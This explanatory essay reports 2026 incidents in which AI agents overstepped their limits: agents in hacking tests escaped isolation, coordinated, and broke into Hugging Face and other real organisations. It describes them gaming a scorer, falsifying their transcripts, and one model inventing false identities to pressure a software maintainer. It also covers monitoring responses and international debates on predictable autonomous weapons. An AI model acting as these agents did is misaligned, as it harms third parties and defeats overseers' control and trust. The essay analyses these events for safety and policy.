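In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute each reported that AI agents had gone beyond their instructions during tests of their hacking skills, and had acted against real organisations or people. These agents write and run their own code, which gives them far more options than a driverless car and makes the ways they might cause harm harder to list. A driverless car's developer can list most of the ways it might cause harm, because the car can do little more than steer, accelerate, brake and signal.

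### Three sets of tests

In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through one specified weakness and prove it by submitting a piece of hidden data called a flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt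 works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning.

According to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had not tried to escape, because a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had given them internet access. One model recognised that it was on the real internet, although its prompt had ruled this out, and stopped.

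Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports that the AI Security Institute ran a fictional hacking exercise 122 times with seven models and counted 19 actions outside the exercise's scope, in 10 of the runs. The Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to test the limits of the models' abilities. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a volunteer who maintains a real software project to approve malicious code. The volunteer refused, and the Institute found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

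### What people had foreseen

Researchers had forecast this kind of behaviour, though not its scale. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, found that agents often violated constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks. According to The Decoder, it described dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the Institute also found that every leading model it tested for cheating did cheat, shortly before it reported on its 122 runs. But the Institute had not anticipated how severe the actions in the 122 runs would be.

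OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company had seen similar behaviour while its staff were using a model built for long tasks. In one case, the model had found a better way to train small language models. It had been told to post results only to the company's internal chat, but the rules of a public contest asked for submissions on a public website, and the model spent an hour finding a way to post there. In another case, it noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and tried to obtain those solutions.

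OpenAI published this on 20 July, a week after the attack and too late to warn the public. But it had restored access to the model "several weeks" earlier, after adding safeguards, so it must have known of these cases before the attack. Its usual tests had missed the behaviour because they covered shorter tasks. Earlier models had also tended to give up when blocked, so a forecaster relying on their record would have expected the new one to do the same.

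Anyone who combined these findings in early July could have predicted that a persistent agent with an impossible task would probably cheat, and might leave its test environment to do so. OpenAI could also have predicted which tasks would cause trouble. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

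More specific warnings were available too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a timeline, from which these entries come:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a file |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal service |
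| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage of that service |
| 8 July | After repairs, agents reach the internet and exchange messages again |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |

An internal team had noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. The managers who handled the outage in July did not know what the messages meant and let the tests resume. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. Outsiders knew even less. Willison (2026) reports that in May OpenAI's agents also attacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the attack. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) describes another case from May, in which agents took over an old German wiki to exchange messages. The public learned of the takeover only in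 September.

Nobody seems to have forecast the date or the target. The agents chose Hugging Face because of what a few of them happened to find on 9 and 10 July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That warning would have been a useful short-range forecast. However, OpenAI improved the system with this incident in mind, so the estimate has the same weakness as Uber's claim that its revised software would have braked for Elaine Herzberg.

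Even experts who knew about the attack guessed wrongly about how and why it happened. Cotra, quoted in Techdirt, was surprised during the investigation because she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and had assumed they wanted to steal the answers.

### Did the agents want the answers?

That was also OpenAI's first explanation. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. Fortune (2026) gave the same reason and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

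Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents had a different reason, which was to learn how to make a cheat look legitimate. Within hours of making contact on 8 July, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the specified way, so they tried to disguise a cheat. They needed to know how the scorer worked, and hoped to find out from records of other test runs stored at Hugging Face.

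The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks by submitting what they already had. An observer who knew their goal and the real scoring rule would have expected them to stop on 8 July. As with the medical agent, the observer also needed to know what the agents believed, including their mistaken beliefs, to predict what they would do.

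The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour with the most recruits, and to label each agent's reasons for joining. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
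| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents acted mainly because of the scorer, and about 30% because of solutions or records. These figures are rough, because the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail and copies of the model that assigned the labels had taken part in the attack. The categories can also overlap, since an agent might want records of other attempts either to copy a solution or to learn about the scorer. A model's written reasoning may not reflect its actual reasoning, as GPT-5.2's answers about the car with failed brakes showed. But the agents' conduct supports the labels, because an agent that only wanted the flag had no need to keep working for days after it could calculate one.

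OpenAI's August account comes closer to METR's but does not adopt it. OpenAI still calls looking up solutions "a primary driver" of the attack, but adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. Suppose OpenAI repeated the test after removing every stored solution the agents could reach. If the agents had attacked Hugging Face for the answers, they would have no reason to attack it again, or would leave once they found none. If they wanted to understand the scorer, they would still go wherever they expected to find information about it, which might be OpenAI's own systems. Now suppose OpenAI gave every agent its flag at the start. Agents that wanted answers would submit the flag and stop, while agents that believed in a stricter scorer would continue.

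The events of July came close to this second test, and the agents carried on. If the shares in the sample held for all 700 attackers, removing the solutions would have removed the main reason for about 210 agents, but not for about 420 others. Hiding the answers would therefore have prevented rather little. Telling the agents truthfully that only the flag counted might have kept them away from Hugging Face, but they would still have cheated.

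One agent's behaviour fits METR's explanation well. It had organised much of the research into cheating, and hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs that the agents had to break into. When the agents it had assigned to look for a connection found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its record ends soon afterwards, so its run may simply have ended.

Nobody can now run the proper experiment on the main model because OpenAI has cut off access to it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cotra said that this also prevented the investigators from testing whether the agents misbehaved because their tasks were impossible or because the tasks involved hacking. She thinks impossibility mattered more. OpenAI had described an agent that lacked a tool it needed for a biology task and also left its test environment and cheated. But some of the Institute's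 agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the exercise as intended, so an impossible task isn't necessary for this behavior.

### "Rogue" and "motive"

Headlines about these incidents often said that agents had "gone rogue". Techdirt's Glyn Moody calls this an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stokel-Walker, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks the word "rogue" hides the decisions of the people who built agents to find weaknesses and then placed them in flawed or permissive environments.

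In her conversation with Patel, Cotra responded to a similar complaint by saying it would be silly to avoid words such as "motive" and "goal" when describing these agents. She argued that developers train them to pursue goals creatively, and that their reasoning shows them forming detailed theories about the scorer and making backup plans. METR wants investigators of serious incidents to ask which motives drove the behaviour and how training produced them.

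"Rogue" is less useful to a forecaster than "hyperfocused" because it means only that an agent has escaped somebody's control, not what the agent will do next. The intentional stance requires a description of a goal and a belief, and such a description led to the different forecasts about removing the answers. These descriptions can also be too vague to predict behavior. "Hyperfocused" sounds like a motive, but it would fit an agent that attacked Hugging Face and one that spent a week on the original problem equally well.

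Mitchell's explanation also implies that agents will not hack unless people ask them to or give them the means. The second condition has good support. OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise its surroundings while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. The first fits the evidence less well, because the biology task and the contest entry had nothing to do with hacking. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, points out that models from several developers have taken unauthorised routes when these looked useful, even though the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent it.

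Cotra also distinguishes habits from plans. The agents were very quick to use a shared message board, possibly because training had rewarded this directly. But nothing like the whole attack on Hugging Face had happened in training, so training cannot have rewarded it and the agents must have planned it. A developer can look for habits by searching training records. Plans are harder to forecast because they depend on what an agent finds in its new surroundings.

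Words such as "motive" mislead most when people assume the motives are human. Patel admitted that he had doubted such stories because he couldn't see why anyone would commit a crime to do well on an unimportant test. A person would accept the lower mark, but these agents had gone through long training that rewarded high marks, so imagining oneself in their place gives the wrong forecast.

Asking the agents what was permitted would not have helped predict their actions either. Many of them wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If asked, it could have correctly said that the attack was not allowed, and a forecast based on that answer would have been wrong.

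### What a measured rate can tell us

Nobody can list in advance every plan an agent might make, so testers now often report how frequently an agent does something it should not. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest released model, in a fully simulated setting. It counted how often the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task by tampering with software that others rely on. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

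Under the Institute's conditions, Astra, the newer model, did this more than four times as often as Sol, so a company replacing Sol with Astra shouldn't rely on Sol's record. The exact rates are less certain than the difference between the models. If the Institute had run each model 48 times, for example, the figures would correspond to 14 runs for Astra and 3 for Sol. A difference that large would rarely be due to chance, but Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 43%.

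Neither figure is a forecast for ordinary use. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off, most customers give their agents different tasks, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in a simulation. The hundredfold drop that OpenAI measured shows how much the setup can matter. If, for illustration, the same drop applied to Astra's 29.2%, the rate would be about 0.3%, but there would still be about a 95% chance of at least one such attack in 1,000 independent runs.

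Runs may not be independent, however. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined the attack. Nearly all were copies of one model with similar tasks, and each could read what the others were doing. A rate measured on agents working alone could not have predicted this, but once the first hundred had joined, it would have been easy to predict what the rest would do.

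An average can also hide differences between models. In the Institute's earlier exercise, agents exceeded their scope in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but nine of those 10 runs used Mythos 5. Five of the other six models never exceeded their scope. If the Institute ran all seven models equally often, Mythos 5 exceeded its scope in about half of its runs.

### Predictability as a condition of release and training

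OpenAI responded to these failures by restricting what it would run or release until it had better evidence of how its models would behave. It paused internal access to its long-task model and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of steps can lead to a forbidden result even if each step looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed some of the old situations, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. The replays are reasonable evidence about known failures, but OpenAI concludes that it can't anticipate every behaviour with a fixed set of tests.

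After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI applied similar conditions to training. In late August it was delaying its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to study how models behaved and gather more evidence that they would stay within their tasks. It also began to require monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI reports that written reasoning is a weaker guide to behaviour in its newest model than in earlier ones.

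Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI could make this decision without a complete explanation of the failures because it knew they happened too often.

OpenAI also published a paper in September on safety cases for training. Such a case must cover a model that does not exist yet and that changes while the evidence is being collected, whereas engineers can test a car before it carries passengers. OpenAI's retrospective analysis found that during one of the training runs behind the Hugging Face model, agents probed their surroundings and communicated without permission increasingly often, and training rewarded some of the probing. Tests at the start of that run would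 have underestimated how often agents did these things by the end.

Developers can partly address this by repeating their tests throughout a run and agreeing in advance on the rate at which they will stop the run. They can also use smaller models to forecast what a larger one will do, but the larger model may be persistent enough to try things the smaller ones never attempted, as OpenAI found with its long-task model. A case for training therefore also needs evidence that the test environment will contain the model if the forecast is wrong. In July, OpenAI relied on an environment it had tested and believed to be secure.

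The record of what agents did during training or testing may be unreliable. Agents had deliberately made false entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The false entries they found were all small, obvious trials meant to fool the automatic scorer, not people, but the investigators could not rule out subtler changes. A developer who forecasts an agent's behaviour from its record needs to know that the agent has not altered it.

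## Proposals to ban unpredictable weapons

OpenAI decided for itself how reliably GPT-6.1 Astra had to stay within its scope before release. Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether international law should set such a condition for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the laws of war, recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting all others.

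### Three verbs and one munition

A loitering munition is a flying weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target, dives onto it and explodes. In some models an operator approves the target, while others can select it themselves. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used weapons such as the Kargu-2, a loitering munition, programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel's account, which Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* reproduces, doesn't establish whether a Kargu-2 chose any of the targets by itself.

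Suppose a commander sends such a munition to destroy a tank in a valley. An engineer understands the munition if she knows what makes it attack, such as a hot engine above a certain size. The commander can predict its effects if he knows how likely it is to hit the tank, a farmer's tractor or nothing. An investigator can explain a strike if she can find out why the munition attacked that object.

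The engineer's understanding is not enough for a prediction, because she may not know what is in the valley. If the munition has a long record of flights over similar valleys, the commander can predict what it will do without understanding it, at least in familiar conditions. Understanding helps most when that record doesn't apply. If all the flights took place in winter, only someone who knows that hot engines attract the munition could warn the commander about tractors at harvest time. The word "understood" therefore adds some protection, but mainly by improving predictions.

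"Explained" is harder to interpret, because the ICRC's sentence could require either an explanation of every strike or only a general account of the weapon's effects. If the munition uses a neural network, people may know its general design and error rate but be unable to find out why it hit one particular tractor. A ban that requires an explanation of every strike would rule out this munition even if it hit the wrong object only once in 10,000 attacks. The same ban could allow a simple heat-seeking munition that did so once in 100 attacks, because anyone can explain its mistakes. If the ban requires only a general account, "explained" adds very little to "understood".

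Because "and" joins the three conditions, a weapon must meet all of them, and failing one is enough for a ban. A later paper from the ICRC (2026) calls for a ban on weapons whose "functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained". A government could argue that this covers only weapons that fail all three conditions, just as "he cannot read or write" normally means that he can do neither. The ICRC presumably didn't intend to weaken its proposal. By adding "functioning", it also made how a weapon works a concern separate from its effects.

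### Reliable on the range, unpredictable in use

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes two kinds of predictability. Technical predictability is how closely a system's performance matches its past performance, for example in tests. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate the system's specific actions once they deploy it. Understandability is how well a given person can grasp why the system does what it does, so it depends on the person's training as well as the system.

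Holland Michel gives the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. It may work perfectly every time, but nobody can say in advance which way it will turn, because nobody knows what it will find inside. All autonomous systems have some operational unpredictability of this kind, since people use them to deal with situations they can't fully anticipate.

For a mapping drone this hardly matters, but for the munition it can determine who dies. Suppose that on the test range the munition recognises a tank 98% of the time and mistakes a tractor for a tank 1% of the time. It examines the vehicles in the valley in random order and attacks the first one that it takes for a tank. With one tank and $n$ tractors, and independent errors, the chance that it attacks the tank is

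$$P(\text{tank}) = \frac{0.98}{n+1}\sum_{k=0}^{n} 0.99^k$$

where $k$ is the number of tractors it examines before it reaches the tank.

| Tractors in the valley | Attacks the tank | Attacks a tractor | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 10 | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| 50 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| 200 | 42% | 57% | Under 1% |

The munition's error rates are the same in every row and match those measured on the test range. A commander can forecast the outcome well if he knows there are ten tractors, but if he knows only that there are between zero and 200, he can't tell whether the chance of hitting a farmer is zero or more than half. Counting the tractors would improve his forecast, but an explanation of the neural network would not tell him how many there are.

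Error rates can also change when real conditions differ from those in testing, a problem called distribution shift. An enemy has good reason to cause such a shift, for instance by parking tanks under farm tarpaulins or putting heaters in decoys.

Commanders can make the munition more predictable by restricting where and when it operates. A commander who confines it to a fenced army base for ten minutes may not know which tank it will hit, but can be fairly sure it won't hit a tractor. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that has carried soldiers but returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. Someone could correctly predict that the munition will hit the bus but be wrong that it will hit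 a military target.

### Why the laws of war need a forecast

The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions states this rule in terms of the harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause and the advantage "anticipated", so a commander must forecast both before launching an attack.

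If each tractor carries two people and a hit kills both, the expected civilian deaths are about 0.1 with ten tractors in the valley and 1.1 with 200. The law has no formula for weighing deaths against a destroyed tank, but a commander has no definite number to weigh if he can't tell whether to expect almost no deaths or more than one. An average over all the munition's past flights doesn't solve this, because the rule applies to each attack and he must use what he knows about this valley.

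Courts also ask what the commander could have known at the time. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried General Lothar Rendulic, whose troops had devastated northern Norway in 1944 to slow a Soviet pursuit that never came. It acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary from the information he had. The case concerned military necessity, but courts approach proportionality similarly, so an attack's outcome doesn't determine whether launching it was lawful.

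An explanation found after the strike comes too late to inform the commander's decision. It can still show whether he ignored a warning or the munition had a fault, and so who should answer for the deaths. Pakistan's delegate drew this distinction in treaty talks in September 2026, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript. He argued that people can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if it is predictable and reliable, and that investigators need it to be traceable and explainable.

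Explanations of earlier failures can help with later decisions, though. Article 36's *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* argues that legally requiring explanations would help reviewers scrutinise weapons still under development, and would also help courts. If testers can explain why the munition attacked a tractor in a trial, they can tell commanders when to expect the same mistake. The explanation then protects civilians by improving a forecast, and testers can check whether the forecast improves.

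### Testing instead of a ban

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, requires developers to test an autonomous weapon's hardware and software and show that it will "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. It doesn't ban weapons that people can't explain. A weapon must operate within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, must stop or request further instructions. If its behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning, developers must test it again.

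Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The directive calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand, and for methods and data that others can audit. It doesn't require an explanation of each strike, so the munition with the neural network could meet the directive based on its test results. But it would fail the stricter reading of the ICRC's criterion that a weapon's effects can be explained.

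The two approaches have more in common on prediction, because a weapon can function as anticipated only if someone has predicted what it will do. They differ in how much they rely on tests for that prediction. By the $3/n$ bound, 300 independent flights without a wrong target would still be compatible with a failure rate of 1%, and the bound applies only in conditions like those of the tests. The directive reduces this problem by requiring realistic opponents, but testers can include only the tricks they have thought of. The directive is also the policy of one government, which can change it on its own, whereas the ICRC wants a treaty.

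### How much prediction is sufficient?

Critics of the ICRC's wording point out that "sufficiently" has no defined threshold. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, an article introducing Holland Michel's study, acknowledges that there has been little clarity about the right thresholds or how to measure and enforce them. Without a threshold, one state could allow a munition with a 5% chance of hitting a tractor while another banned it, and both could claim to follow the rule.

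Supporters can reply that the laws of war already depend on words such as "excessive" and "feasible", and that no single numerical limit would suit both a munition over open sea and one over a town. This reply is good for rules on how a weapon is used, because a court can consider the circumstances, but weaker for a ban on the weapon itself, because an engineer must know before building it whether it will be legal. States could make such a ban clearer by specifying who must make the forecast, with what information and about which effects, and then testing how accurate those forecasts are in unfamiliar places, though they would still have to agree on how much error to accept.

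The word "sufficiently" also narrows the proposed ban, which could otherwise cover every autonomous weapon, even one aimed at a lone warship in an empty sea. In a talk published by SafeGround (2021), an Australian organisation, an ICRC speaker said that the user of any autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where, so the consequences are "always unpredictable to a degree".

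Another objection is that human soldiers are unpredictable too. They panic, misread what they see and sometimes invent reasons for their actions afterwards. *I, Black Box* (Kovite, 2019) compares the demand for explainable AI with the limits of human deliberation. If an unexplained munition hit fewer civilians than human soldiers did, banning it could lead to more deaths.

One reply is that a soldier, unlike a munition, has legal duties. He can refuse to fire when he sees a child on a targeted tractor, and a court can punish him if he doesn't. The person who launches a munition must make the whole legal judgement beforehand, and so needs a better forecast than an officer who sends out a trained soldier. Copies of one munition also share their weaknesses, as copies of a language model do. These are good reasons to demand that the weapon be more predictable. They are weaker reasons to demand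 an explanation of every strike, since courts accept that people often can't fully explain their own decisions. The claim that a munition would hit fewer civilians is also a forecast, and it needs evidence from places like those where armies will use the weapon.

### What the Geneva drafts required

States have negotiated over these words under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS).

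The wording on prediction and explanation changed repeatedly. *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella, 2024) quotes an early version and criticises the states that opposed it. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) is the version of 18 December 2025, and the ICRC's working paper describes the draft of July 2026. In den Bosch then suggested further changes, which the experts debated in September.

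| Version | On prediction | On explanation |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Effects must be "adequately predictable, reliable" | Effects must also be "traceable and explainable" |
| December 2025 | Prohibits use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires | States should ensure that people understand the weapon's limitations and anticipated effects, with no mention of explainability |
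| July 2026 | Keeps the prohibition and adds predictability and reliability | Adds traceability and explainability |
| Chair's suggestions, debated in September 2026 | Applies predictability to effects as well as operation, and removes "adequate" | Keeps traceability and explainability |

The December prohibition applies to weapons "in the circumstances of their use", so the same munition could be lawful over the army base but not over the valley. The ICRC's proposal also covers weapons whose design makes their effects too hard to predict.

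In September, Russia objected that the terms "predictability", "traceability" and "explainability" were unclear and that it didn't know how states would apply them, but it offered to help define them. The United States argued that the prohibition on effects that people can't anticipate and limit was unclear and that existing law already covered it. Varella reports that in 2024 the United States had also opposed all four terms in the first row of the table because existing law doesn't require them.

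The ICRC agrees that the prohibition reflects existing law on indiscriminate attacks but regards it as essential to the text. Both positions make sense, because repeating a rule adds no new duty, but a commander could more easily overlook the existing rule, which doesn't mention machines that choose their own targets.

Mexico, Peru, Pakistan and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots supported the terms for prediction and explanation. Ukraine, which is at war, backed predictability and reliability as "ordinary common sense", according to the UN transcript of the next meeting. Australia and Singapore wanted to restore a qualifier such as "adequately". The United Kingdom asked for "sufficiently", and pointed out that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning. It also suggested that a weapon's behaviour should be explainable to the people who decide on its development and use.

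The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Shortly beforehand, Türkiye had put on record that it understood the paragraphs containing "must" only as reflecting states' existing obligations, according to the UN transcript of that meeting. Austria later complained that a few delegations had got important paragraphs deleted at the last minute. In den Bosch presented the result a week later, in a meeting recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He described a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of LAWS in different circumstances. He didn't mention predictability or explainability, but he was summarising, so the report may still include them.

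### The Review Conference of November 2026

The parties to the convention met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 countries wanted binding rules. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those that opposed them, and that Russia's procedural objections forced several meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

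On 21 November, the parties agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts may also recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. It noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed negotiations the month before.

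The conference therefore created no new legal duty to make autonomous weapons predictable or explainable. The existing laws of war still apply, so a commander who can't reasonably predict what a munition will hit already has a legal reason not to launch it. Varella argued in 2024 that supporters of a treaty should negotiate through the General Assembly, where a few states can't block the majority. They might get stronger wording, but Russia and the United States could refuse to sign the treaty.
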